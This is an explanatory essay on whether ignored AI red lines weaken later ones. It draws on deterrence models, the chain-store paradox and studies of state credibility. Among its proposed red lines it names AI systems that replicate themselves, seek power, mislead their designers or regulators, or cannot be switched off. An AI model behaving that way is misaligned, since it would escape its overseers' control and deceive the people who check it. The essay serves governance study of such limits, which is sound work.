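# Red lines in AI governance: does ignoring one weaken the next?

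## What is a red line, and what is it supposed to do?

A red line is a limit that someone announces in advance, with a stated or implied warning that crossing it will bring a response. The idea is as old as threats, as Robinson, Diehl and Pack note in *Crossing the Red Line*, though the phrase became common in foreign policy only recently. Two cases made the phrase famous. In August 2012 the US president, Barack Obama, called the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war a red line. A month later Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew one on a chart at the United Nations to show how far he would let Iran go in enriching uranium. Since 2024 scientists, companies and campaigners have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), where the proposed limits cover, for example, software that copies itself without human approval or helps someone design a biological weapon.

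David Manheim argued in a comment on the forum LessWrong that each red line everybody ignores makes it less useful to draw the next. Whether this erosion argument is right depends a good deal on what the line was for, and people draw red lines for at least four purposes.

### The parts of a red line

In *Thin Red Lines*, an essay on Israeli and American threats against Syria and Iran, Guzansky (2013) describes a red line as a tripwire that consists of a prohibited act and the retaliation the other side can expect for it. He adds that its effect depends on whether the side making the threat is able and willing to carry it out. Someone also has to notice the crossing, so a complete red line has four parts: the limit, someone able to see it crossed, an announced response, and an actor able and willing to deliver that response.

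Like a red line, a speed limit has four parts: the number on the sign, the camera that detects speeding, the fine in the traffic code, and the court that collects it. No fine goes out if there is no camera, and drivers learn to ignore fines that no court collects. For an AI model, the limit might be a capability threshold, a level of measured or judged ability at which a developer or government has said that specified safeguards or a halt will follow. Whoever tests the model detects whether it has reached the threshold. Enforcement falls to whoever can order the halt, which at present is often the company that built the model.

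Many real red lines are incomplete. The American and Israeli lines on Iran specified the forbidden conduct but not the retaliation, because, as Guzansky explains, a government that names its punishment gives up room to manoeuvre. But giving up that freedom also makes a threat more credible, meaning that others are more likely to believe the response will follow. An analyst whom DW interviewed for *Political 'red lines'* called such lines a bluff that contains a dilemma, since the government does not want to impose heavy sanctions but must do so once someone crosses the line.

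In AI governance, definitions of red lines often leave out the response to a crossing. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign, defines them as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and discusses enforcement separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of thinking to the ethics of absolute constraints and to humanitarian law and arms control, under which states ban chemical weapons or landmines outright instead of trying to manage the risk. Others use the term as diplomats do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, treats red lines as triggers for large responses by developers or governments. Two people can therefore agree that "we need red lines" when one means an absolute prohibition and the other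 means a threat to respond.

### Four jobs

The best-known purpose of a red line is deterrence, which means keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. For example, a shopkeeper puts up a notice that she calls the police on every shoplifter. A regulator might likewise tell AI developers that it will bar from the market any model that gives novices working instructions for a nerve agent.

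A red line can also state a norm, a shared prohibition that can restrain people even when nobody will punish them for breaking it. Most people queue for a bus, for example, even though there is no fine for pushing in. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither side announced a penalty for breaking the understanding.

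Other lines bind the people who set them. A gambler, for example, tells his wife that he will leave the table once he has lost fifty pounds. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set a similar line in its Preparedness Framework, its safety framework (a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards). The company wrote that it would "halt further development" of models above a critical level of ability in cyberattack until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

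The remaining purpose of a red line is to raise an alarm that prompts others to act. For example, villagers might paint a mark on a bridge pier and agree to leave when the river reaches it, though the mark does nothing to stop the river from rising. Manheim's worry about AI is mostly about red lines used as alarms. He imagines having to announce that dozens of people have died in an AI-enabled chemical attack, and the public treating it as one more unsurprising crossed line when they should have recognised that it was far beyond any reasonable limit.

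A single red line may do several of these jobs, some better than others. According to Guzansky, Iran crossed a series of Israeli red lines on its nuclear programme, and each time Israel drew a new one closer to the bomb. He thinks this damaged Israel's credibility, but that if the aim was to rouse other governments, Israel "succeeded to a considerable degree".

### Deterrence in one inequality

An actor holds back when

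$$p \times c > g$$

where $p$ is the probability, as the actor sees it, that a response will come, $c$ is what the response would cost the actor, and $g$ is what the actor gains by crossing. The probability has two factors inside it, the chance that someone sees the crossing and the chance that they then respond.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would earn 10 million dollars by releasing a forbidden model and would be fined 40 million if punished. It expects the regulator to notice 60 per cent of violations and to act on half of those. The probability of punishment, $p$, is then 0.3 and the expected cost is 12 million, so the developer holds back. Then a rival openly crosses the line and goes unpunished, and the developer now expects the regulator to act on only a third of the violations it notices. This lowers $p$ to 0.2 and the expected cost to 8 million, so releasing the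 model becomes profitable even though the fine and the chance of detection have not changed. In its simplest form, the erosion effect is this fall in $p$ for everyone who sees a violation go unpunished.

International law and existing sanctions also affect these terms. Robinson and colleagues argue that international law often forbids the threatened response, especially a military one, so the target thinks it less likely to happen. Threats of sanctions also carry less weight against a state already under heavy sanctions, because few painful measures remain, which is a problem with $c$. Success is also hard to prove, because if the forbidden act never happens, the other side may never have intended it.

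For the gravest AI risks, the inequality fails in a different way. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines, liability and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. Afterwards, there might be nobody left to impose a penalty. A developer could also cause such a loss by accident, without weighing the gain against the penalty. The article therefore calls for proof of safety before deployment.

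This arithmetic alone cannot explain the other three jobs. People follow a norm partly because they think the act is wrong and expect others to agree, so the norm may survive an unpunished crossing if that crossing draws general condemnation. With a self-binding commitment, the party that would gain from crossing also decides on the response, so it chooses $p$ instead of guessing it, and it can rewrite the limit the week before reaching it. An alarm does not depend on an opponent's calculations. It is supposed to work when the line is crossed, and it succeeds if the people who hear it act.

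If guilt, embarrassment and public outrage were counted as penalties, the formula would cover all this, but the inequality would then hold almost by definition and would no longer show what an ignored line damages. An unpunished crossing that lowers a rival's estimate of $p$ might leave a taboo intact, or might even alert an audience that had not been paying attention.

### What the limit applies to

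AI red lines also differ in whether they limit a system's use, behaviour or capability. For surveillance, a limit on use would forbid a city to run AI-based mass surveillance in public places, even if it owned a system that could do so. A limit on behaviour would require the system itself never to track a user's neighbours, even if the user had a legitimate interest in home security. A limit on capability would stop a developer from releasing a model that can identify and follow any passer-by, whether or not it ever does so.

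The distinction between uses and behaviours comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council that the Forum convened. They expect governments to police uses through penalties after the fact, as they do other human conduct, and to police behaviour partly through design requirements that apply before a system goes on sale. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate concentrates on capability limits, which would require developers to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability before it reaches the market.

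Nuclear diplomacy is the closest precedent. Altman and Miller study red lines that cap a state's nuclear capabilities, such as lines against enriching uranium or testing a weapon. Robinson and colleagues write that a line set at an early stage catches states that may want only civilian power, while one set at a late stage leaves little time to stop a state that wants a bomb. AI has the same dual-use problem, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them.

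A red line can limit either an act, such as releasing a particular model, or an event, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills dozens. One can say who performed an act. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, though it requires developers to assess and publish such risks beforehand. Red lines based on events are good for alerting the public, because people need no technical training to understand them, but they are poor at triggering action in time, because the harm has already happened when anyone responds. Jackson and colleagues also report that it is hard to establish how far AI, rather than the humans involved, was responsible for an incident.

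### Where AI red lines came from

Three documents set the terms of the present debate. The earliest came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. On 10 and 11 March 2024 the group met in Beijing, and 24 experts signed the resulting statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five lines:

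- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should have the means to duplicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and lend a hand. The ban extends to building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
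- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception.** No system should be able consistently to mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood of crossing the other lines, or its capability to do so.

The wording mixes capabilities with behavior. The lines on replication, cyberattack and deception cover what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them in a laboratory without harming anyone, while the line on power seeking covers what a system does.

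The signatories asked governments to register large models and training runs immediately, and to make access to global markets depend on domestic rules that meet an international standard. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Tests for the lines were to be ready before any meaningful risk of a crossing, but the statement sets no date. The signatories also could not impose any response themselves. They met again in Venice that September to work on enforcement, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

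On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to describe what the company would do if it reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

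Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, called these thresholds red lines in the UK government's press release for the event, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They are self-binding, since each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and carries out the response. The pledges also allow companies to change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. In the same release, Bengio welcomed the pledges but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

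The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed it at the start, and it now has the support of over 300 people and 90 organisations. It leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but offers examples ranging from AI control of nuclear launch to systems that nobody can switch off. For enforcement, it suggests a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and punish, and an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The organisers' suggested timetable has a more modest goal for the end of 2026, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, which would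 leave the treaty still to be written.

None of the three documents settles what makes a limit suitable as a red line. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum propose three properties: clarity (people can define and measure the forbidden behaviour), obvious unacceptability (a violation does severe harm and clearly breaks social norms), and universality (the line applies across contexts, places and times). Some of their own examples lack at least one of these. Whether a system has "advised" on a weapon depends on what the user already knew, and defamation law varies by country.

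Clarity is the hardest of the three to get. According to the article on the OECD's site, self-replication is easier to define than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions. Yet a LessWrong post, *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, describes debates over self-replication turning into arguments about whether a given case counts. A vague line makes such disputes more likely, and an opponent can exploit it. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of the land grabs between states since 1918 targeted a grey area. But a precise line shows an opponent exactly how much is still allowed, and for AI it may miss the danger altogether. One participant in the interview study complained that the more concrete a red line on self-improving AI becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway growth in ability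 that originally worried people.

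## How would an ignored red line weaken the next one?

Manheim made the erosion argument in a LessWrong post on 8 February 2026 and in the comments below it. The post lists red lines that he thinks AI systems have already crossed. He writes that people who proposed such lines assumed a dangerous capability would appear, everyone would notice, and something would change. Instead, he sees capabilities arriving in products while people argue about definitions. He allows that things might turn out fine, because current methods of making models safe may mostly work.

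### The exchange between Manheim and von Wendt

One of the post's targets was Karl von Wendt, a German science fiction novelist who publishes as Karl Olsberg and blogs about the risks of AI. In *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), he had asked what a global law against dangerous AI should forbid. He replied to Manheim that he had only wanted to know how people could decide when to stop, and that he still thought lines were necessary. He wrote that past failures don't show that lines are useless, just as a murder doesn't show that criminal law is unnecessary.

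The comparison shows that a crossing does not by itself discredit a line. But it doesn't address Manheim's worry about crossings that bring no response, because police investigate murders and courts jail murderers. A closer comparison would be a town where the council keeps passing new laws against murder but nobody investigates murders.

Manheim answered that red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them". He joked about a reservoir with a sign forbidding people to drink below a certain level. Whenever the water gets too low, the managers move the sign down five feet and call it restructuring the baseline. Von Wendt agreed that a line nobody respects is useless and that enforcement matters most. But he saw no gain in giving up on lines, because it is a signal when a company ignores or redraws one. Manheim disagreed, citing his example of the chemical attack that people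 shrug off as one more crossed line. Von Wendt then conceded that numbness is a danger and that it is bad to draw too many lines that everyone then ignores.

Both sides want enforced red lines and think unenforced ones do little to stop anybody. Their remaining disagreement is over whether to keep drawing lines that nobody is ready to enforce.

Von Wendt's point about signals deserves more attention than it got in the thread. When a developer breaks a voluntary promise and goes unpunished, rivals learn that they risk little by breaking theirs, while a legislator who had trusted such promises learns that they don't bind anyone and may vote for a law. So an ignored line could weaken the next voluntary line but strengthen the case for a compulsory one. Neither man offers evidence about which effect is more common.

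They also meant different things by "red line". Von Wendt meant rules for developers' decisions, such as limits on the computing power used in training and required safety tests. He explicitly excluded alarm signals, the red lines that numbness would damage most.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim does not spell out how the fate of one line affects the next. Suppose a block of flats bans parking in the fire lane, and the caretaker does nothing when a van parks there. Drivers may conclude that he never tows anyone. Residents may start to think of the lane as ordinary parking. After ten notices about the lane, people may stop reading notices. The caretaker, who had promised himself he would tow the next van, may find it easier to let that one go too.

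These are four separate mechanisms, and they predict different things about which lines will suffer.

| What changes | Which later lines lose force | When the damage should be small |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be violators think the enforcer is weak | Lines with the same enforcer, or one they think similar | They doubt that the enforcer saw the crossing, or a new enforcer takes over |
| People see the conduct as normal | Lines against similar conduct, whoever draws them | Many people condemn the crossing, even if nobody punishes it |
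| People stop paying attention to alarms | Any line meant to alert the same audience | Alarms are rare, or visible harm followed the earlier ones |
| The author gets used to breaking promises | The same author's later promises | Breaking the first promise cost the author something |

### Losing faith in the enforcer

The first mechanism is the fall in $p$, the perceived chance of a response. We can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how large that fall should be. In an example with invented figures, a developer is unsure whether a regulator is resolute or weak, and puts the probability that it is resolute at 0.6. A resolute regulator responds to a crossing with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.1. We assume for now that the regulator sees every crossing.

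Before anyone has crossed a line, the developer expects a response with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

Then a rival crosses a line and nothing happens. A resolute regulator would have let this pass one time in ten, a weak one nine times in ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the developer's new belief that the regulator is resolute:

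$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 0.14.$$

If a developer would gain 3 by crossing a red line and lose 10 if punished, it holds back only as long as it thinks punishment is more than 30 per cent likely.

| Unanswered crossings so far | Belief that the regulator is resolute | Expected chance of a response | Expected penalty | Does a gain of 3 tempt the developer? |
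|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.58 | 5.8 | No |
| One | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Two | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.1 | Yes |

Deterrence fails after the first unanswered crossing. A second unanswered crossing does much less harm, because the developer already thinks the regulator is probably weak, and even a weak regulator responds one time in ten. This mechanism therefore doesn't support the idea that each ignored line does about as much damage as the last. If the regulator instead punishes the second crossing, the developer's belief that the regulator is not weak rises from 0.14 back to 0.6, because in this example one response counts for as much as one lapse.

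An ignored red line does less damage to a regulator's credibility if the regulator had little to begin with. Suppose the developer had started out believing there was only a 0.1 probability that the regulator was resolute. The expected chance of a response would then have been 0.18, too low to deter anyone, and one unanswered crossing would lower that chance to 0.11. Manheim says today's AI red lines "can't be enforced". If developers have always known that, they cannot have learned much from seeing the lines ignored, and most of the damage he fears would have to come through the other mechanisms.

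#### When the regulator may not have noticed

Detection changes what people can infer. Suppose the regulator notices only half of all crossings, and the developer knows about its rival's crossing but can't tell whether the regulator does. A resolute regulator would then fail to respond 55 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.5 \times 0.9$), and a weak one 95 per cent of the time. The developer's belief becomes

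$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.55}{0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.33}{0.71} \approx 0.46.$$

With imperfect detection, it falls from 0.6 to 0.46, rather than to 0.14 as it did with perfect detection. The drop is smaller because the regulator's silence may only mean that it didn't know the line had been crossed.

But poor detection also halves the initial chance of punishment, from 0.58 to 0.29. The expected penalty is then 2.9, just below the gain of 3, so the line does not deter the developer even before the first crossing. With these numbers, the regulator has to notice at least 52 per cent of crossings to deter the developer. A regulator that cannot see what happens inside AI companies might keep its reputation for resolve without deterring them.

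#### When the enforcer changes

The calculation also assumes that the regulator who ignored the first crossing will judge the second, and won't have changed in between. If a new agency takes over and the developer thinks its character is unrelated to the old one's, the developer's belief goes back to 0.6 and deterrence returns. The same applies if an election or a frightening accident has made the old regulator more resolute.

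Usually people will think that the old verdict still tells them something. Let $r$ be the developer's estimate of the chance that it still applies. If it does not apply, the developer goes back to its original 0.6, so its belief is now

$$0.14\,r + 0.6\,(1 - r).$$

Deterrence needs a belief of at least 0.25, and the formula gives that much as long as $r$ is below about 0.77. So the old lapse could stop the new line from deterring the developer only if the developer were fairly confident that nothing had changed. AI red lines have come from scientists, companies, campaigners and governments, and it is far from obvious that a company's broken promise is much evidence of how a government would enforce a law.

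### The chain-store paradox

This way of reasoning about reputation comes from economists who studied price wars. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) described a game in which a chain store faces possible competitors in one market after another. Each rival decides whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts both. In this analogy, the chain is the enforcer, opening a shop is crossing a red line, and the price war is the announced response.

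Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set out the payoffs as follows:

| What happens | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | $a$ (more than 1) |
| The rival enters and the chain tolerates it | $b$ (between 0 and 1) | 0 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | $b - 1$ (a loss) | −1 |

A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, works backwards from the last of 20 markets to show that the chain would never fight, even though common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest. In the twentieth market, no later rivals remain to be scared, so the chain tolerates the newcomer and avoids the cost of a price war. Everyone can see this coming, so fighting in the nineteenth market would not frighten the twentieth rival, and the chain tolerates the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier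 market, back to the first. Selten thought real people would behave differently, and called this clash between theory and plausible behaviour the chain-store paradox.

Under these assumptions there can be no erosion effect. All the rivals know from the start that the chain will give way, so they learn nothing by watching it happen. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) describes past behaviour in Selten's game as "utterly irrelevant" to forecasting what the chain will do next.

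Both 1982 papers avoid the paradox by adding a little doubt. In Kreps and Wilson's version, rivals see a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing a market. This gives a weak chain a reason to fight, because fighting keeps rivals unsure. With $n$ markets left, a rival stays out if it puts the chance of a tough chain above $b^n$. If $b$ is one half, the threshold with ten markets left is 1 in 1,024, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out. In the last few markets, the threshold rises and the bluff begins to fail.

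In this model, however, a tough chain always fights, so a chain that tolerates even one rival proves itself weak. Every later rival then enters, and continues to believe the chain is weak even if it starts fighting again. Kreps and Wilson admit that this fragility is part of what makes reputation so powerful in their model, because a chain that can lose its reputation in one market will fight hard to keep it.

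So whether the damage can be repaired depends largely on whether people think a resolute enforcer would ever let a crossing pass. In the regulator example, a resolute enforcer did so one time in ten, and a single response repaired the damage. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a tough chain never does, so the damage is permanent. AI regulators will probably be more like the regulator in the example, because even a determined one might hesitate over a disputed test result or a trivial breach.

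Kreps and Wilson also show when an enforcer won't defend its reputation. If being left alone in a market is worth 2 to a weak chain, and it values each market at less than a third of the one before, it gives way at the first challenge. An outgoing government or a company that expects the next few months to decide its future might be in that position.

The models also give a reason for hope, since consistent enforcement leads to few challenges and most of its burden comes early. In one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, rivals initially see about a one-in-a-thousand chance that a chain fights automatically. If the chain fights every time, at most four rivals will ever challenge it, however many markets there are. If the initial chance is one in a million, at most nine will.

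In Milgrom and Roberts's account, a reputation can form only when people are unsure about someone's options or motives and either deal with that person repeatedly or can watch others do so. AI red lines meet the first condition when a government with the power to punish violations draws them. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 could not punish anyone, and everybody knew it, so a developer who ignored their red lines revealed nothing about the scientists' resolve.

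Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that a chain's reputation can survive even if every rival privately knows the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Selten's argument works only if the weakness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A red-line violation that draws no response could therefore do more harm if it is front-page news than if every company has heard about it through gossip.

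### When nobody else reacts

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that fire alarms also work by creating common knowledge. Yudkowsky starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire in a room and let smoke seep in. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students reported it 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

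Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, yet people walk out when they hear the bell. They know that everyone else has heard it too, and that leaving won't make them look foolish.

An ignored red line might change what counts as normal in the same way. Suppose a company releases a model that crosses a line many scientists had endorsed, and the scientists carry on as usual. Each may be privately alarmed but sees the others say nothing, and the next company to consider a similar release sees no apparent objection from the industry. This could happen even if no regulator was ever involved.

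The mechanism matters a good deal for von Wendt's original proposal, which relied more on shared judgment than on punishment. He wrote that most people don't let their children play with radioactive toys because they all understand it would be stupid. He hoped that a similar understanding of what makes an AI dangerous might keep people from building one, at least for a while, even without a global law. A reader he had asked for feedback wondered how long it would take some idiot to build it anyway, but also noted that far fewer people have access to the necessary computing power than to aquarium cleaner. The understanding would therefore have to hold only within a much smaller group, though everyone in a small group notices when one member ignores it and the others stay quiet.

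### Dulled alarms

Yudkowsky's main claim in the essay is that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He expects no sign, ten years or even two years ahead, that everyone accepts as the moment to act. There will be signs of progress, he argues, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. After any later achievement, people can again say that the task turned out to be easier than it looked. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, introduced the essay with its warning that people who wait until they feel certain will act too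 late to help much.

Red lines can be seen as an attempt to create the missing fire alarm by agreeing beforehand what will count as a warning sign. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly suggested asking researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, then going back to them when it happened. Manheim thinks red lines have failed as alarms because people reopen the argument about definitions once the capability arrives. If Yudkowsky is right that people always will, AI red lines never had much value as alarms, so ignoring them could not have destroyed much value.

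Manheim's worry about numbness also implies that each ignored alarm makes people slower to react to the next. A comment on his post gives this some anecdotal support. The commenter admitted to having grown complacent and half forgotten how alarming it was when an earlier model, probably OpenAI's o3, showed that it could help with biological weapons.

Fire alarms are an awkward case for the theory that repeated false alarms numb people. Yudkowsky says he cannot remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. If the theory were right, people should have stopped responding long ago. Some have, including one reader who replied that he normally ignores fire alarms, but most people still walk out. Another reader suggested that they do so because schools drilled them from childhood. Walking out is also easy and takes about ten minutes, whereas pausing the development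 of an AI model could make a company lose its lead. People may go on obeying alarms that are nearly always false so long as obeying is easy and they have practised it. Each time an AI red line is crossed and nobody responds, people could be practising not responding.

The effect also depends on whether harm follows. Suppose experts warn that a certain ability would be dangerous, companies release models that have it, and a year later nobody has been hurt. The public might reasonably conclude that the experts drew the line too early and trust the next line less, even if every enforcer remained resolute. If visible harm had followed, the experts would have more authority the next time. Manheim says that plenty of concrete harm has already occurred and has changed little, so he would not expect even a disaster to restore attention automatically. Another commenter disagreed and predicted that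 governments would act once enough people had died, because safety rules are "written in blood".

### Broken promises

The fourth mechanism concerns lines that people draw for themselves. Once the gambler has played on past his fifty-pound limit, he knows that nothing terrible happens when he breaks the promise, and he has an excuse ready for next time. A company that has explained why a commitment no longer fits the circumstances can reuse the explanation, and the managers who objected the first time may have left or stopped objecting. This effect doesn't require an outside enforcer and could occur even if the first breach stayed secret. If it does occur, those who break their first promise should go on to break others, while those who keep their first promise should go on keeping them.

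Yudkowsky saw a pattern like this among donors in the early years of his institute. People who had given the year before were likely to give again, while those who had planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give next year. He concluded that putting things off is addictive. He advised students who meant to donate later in life to give about five dollars every three months, to avoid the habit of saying "later".

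The pattern among donors may not show that putting off one gift affects the next. Generous people give every year and ungenerous people do not, so the same pattern would appear without any such effect. Separating habit from character would require comparing similar people, some of whom broke their first promise by accident.

Yudkowsky offers an explanation that would make all four mechanisms unnecessary, which he calls the law of continued failure. A country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become careful when thieves expose a hundred million of them, because the carelessness that caused the disaster remains. By the same reasoning, a government that ignores one AI red line will probably ignore the next, but the first failure need not have caused the second. Weak institutions and commercial pressure could have caused both. A long list of ignored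 lines, such as Manheim's, fits this explanation as well as it fits erosion. Distinguishing the two would require a case in which the second line would have held if nobody had drawn and ignored the first.

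## Does a government that backs down lose credibility?

Governments have fought wars partly because they feared that backing down would make their later threats less credible. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 US Defense Department memo that attributed 70 per cent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, and only 30 per cent to the direct benefits of keeping South Vietnam from communism. Political scientists still disagree about whether such a reputation is worth protecting. But they have more evidence than anyone studying AI red lines, because states have been threatening each other and backing down for centuries, and historians have recorded many of the results.

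The debate is about reputation for resolve, which is what others infer from a state's past conduct about its willingness to carry out threats. Small Wars Journal (2026) distinguishes this from reliability, which is an ally's view of whether the United States is willing and able to protect it. A retreat might therefore alarm allies without making adversaries less cautious.

### Are all commitments connected?

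Thomas Schelling, who developed the theory of reputation during the Cold War, thought a state's commitments were interdependent, so if it gave way in Asia, rivals would test it in Europe, even over an unrelated issue. He judged that the deaths of 30,000 Americans in the Korean War were "undoubtedly worth it" because they raised Soviet expectations of how the United States would behave elsewhere. In his book *Arms and Influence*, he called a reputation for resolve "one of the few things worth fighting over", a line HuffPost (2013) quoted during the debate about Syria.

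In the regulator example, $r$ was the chance that an old judgment about an enforcer still applies. Schelling in effect assumed that $r$ stays high even when the opponent, the region and the issue all change. If he was right, a government that let one AI company break a rule would weaken its threats to every other company, and perhaps its threats over trade as well.

### The price of an empty threat

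James Fearon, another political scientist, argued that citizens punish their leaders politically for making public threats and then backing down. He called these penalties audience costs. Albert Wolf explains in an essay for the Modern War Institute that backing down makes a leader look incompetent at foreign policy. Democratic leaders and some autocrats can lose office over it, but Stalin could have bluffed without that worry.

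Audience costs can make a threat more believable. In a simple version, a government carries out its threat when

$$v + a > k$$

where $v$ is the value of what it is defending, $a$ is the audience cost of backing down, and $k$ is the cost of responding. Suppose the stake is worth 3 to the government and a response would cost 5. If it makes the threat privately, $a$ is zero and it will not respond. If it makes the threat on television and would lose 4 in public support by retreating, the left side rises to 7 and it will respond. An opponent who knows this will take the public threat seriously and ignore the private one.

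Credibility can also erode if voters forgive the first retreat, because opponents then learn that $a$ is small. They have less reason to believe the next public threat, even if they think no worse of the leader's character.

The evidence for audience costs, the punishment voters impose on leaders who back down, is mixed. Wolf reports that democracies tend to win crises, which some researchers credit to these costs. In some survey experiments people penalised such leaders, while in others they did not mind if the leader had a plausible explanation. Critics who work from historical cases think that audience costs hardly exist and that opponents take little notice of them. The costs are also hard to observe, because a politician who expects to be punished for an empty threat will seldom make one.

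Wolf's own case is Israel's war in Lebanon in 2006. The prime minister, Ehud Olmert, announced that Israel would fight until Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had released two kidnapped soldiers, disarmed and left southern Lebanon. He did not achieve this, and the public overwhelmingly disapproved of his performance. He stayed in office by bringing more parties into his coalition, but Wolf considers him a lame duck from then on. But Israelis may have been judging how the war went, and might have been just as angry if Olmert had promised nothing.

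Voters have also supported leaders who backed down. Wolf notes that Americans largely approved when Obama did not strike Syria, and that the British and French publics welcomed the Munich agreement of 1938 because their leaders had avoided a war. A developer that breaks its promise to pause might likewise face little backlash if its customers like the new model.

### What opponents learn from a retreat

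Jonathan Mercer doubts that opponents learn much from a retreat. In *Reputation and international politics*, he used a series of crises before the First World War to test deterrence theory against social psychology. His argument rests on people's tendency to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. For example, a tenant whose landlord refuses to lower the rent thinks he is greedy, but if he lowers it, she assumes he was having trouble finding tenants.

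Mercer argues that people attribute an adversary's firmness to its character because they dislike it, but attribute its retreat to circumstances, which may be different next time, because they welcome it. States can therefore earn a reputation for toughness among their adversaries but not one for weakness. If he is right, $p$, the perceived chance of a response, should hardly fall after an unanswered crossing, at least among those who welcomed the lack of response.

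When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, US secretary of state Dean Acheson was certain that America's credibility was at stake, according to Mercer, whom Appel (2013) quotes in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*. Mercer studied the Korean War and the crises before 1914, and concluded that leaders did worry about their reputations but that their worries were "often mistaken".

A recent study fits the half of his theory that concerns toughness. Chubb (2026) found in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* that people who felt more negatively about China judged it more resolved in a crisis, so dislike may stop people from noticing weakness.

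Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It compares two theories of how leaders judge a threat. In the "past actions" theory, they look at whether the other side has kept its word. In the "current calculus" theory, they look at the other side's power and what it has at stake now. Press tested both theories on records of what leaders said to each other in crises over Nazi Germany's expansion, Berlin and Cuba.

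Although Britain and France repeatedly broke commitments and gave way to Hitler in the 1930s, Press (2004) found in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders still believed their threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany.

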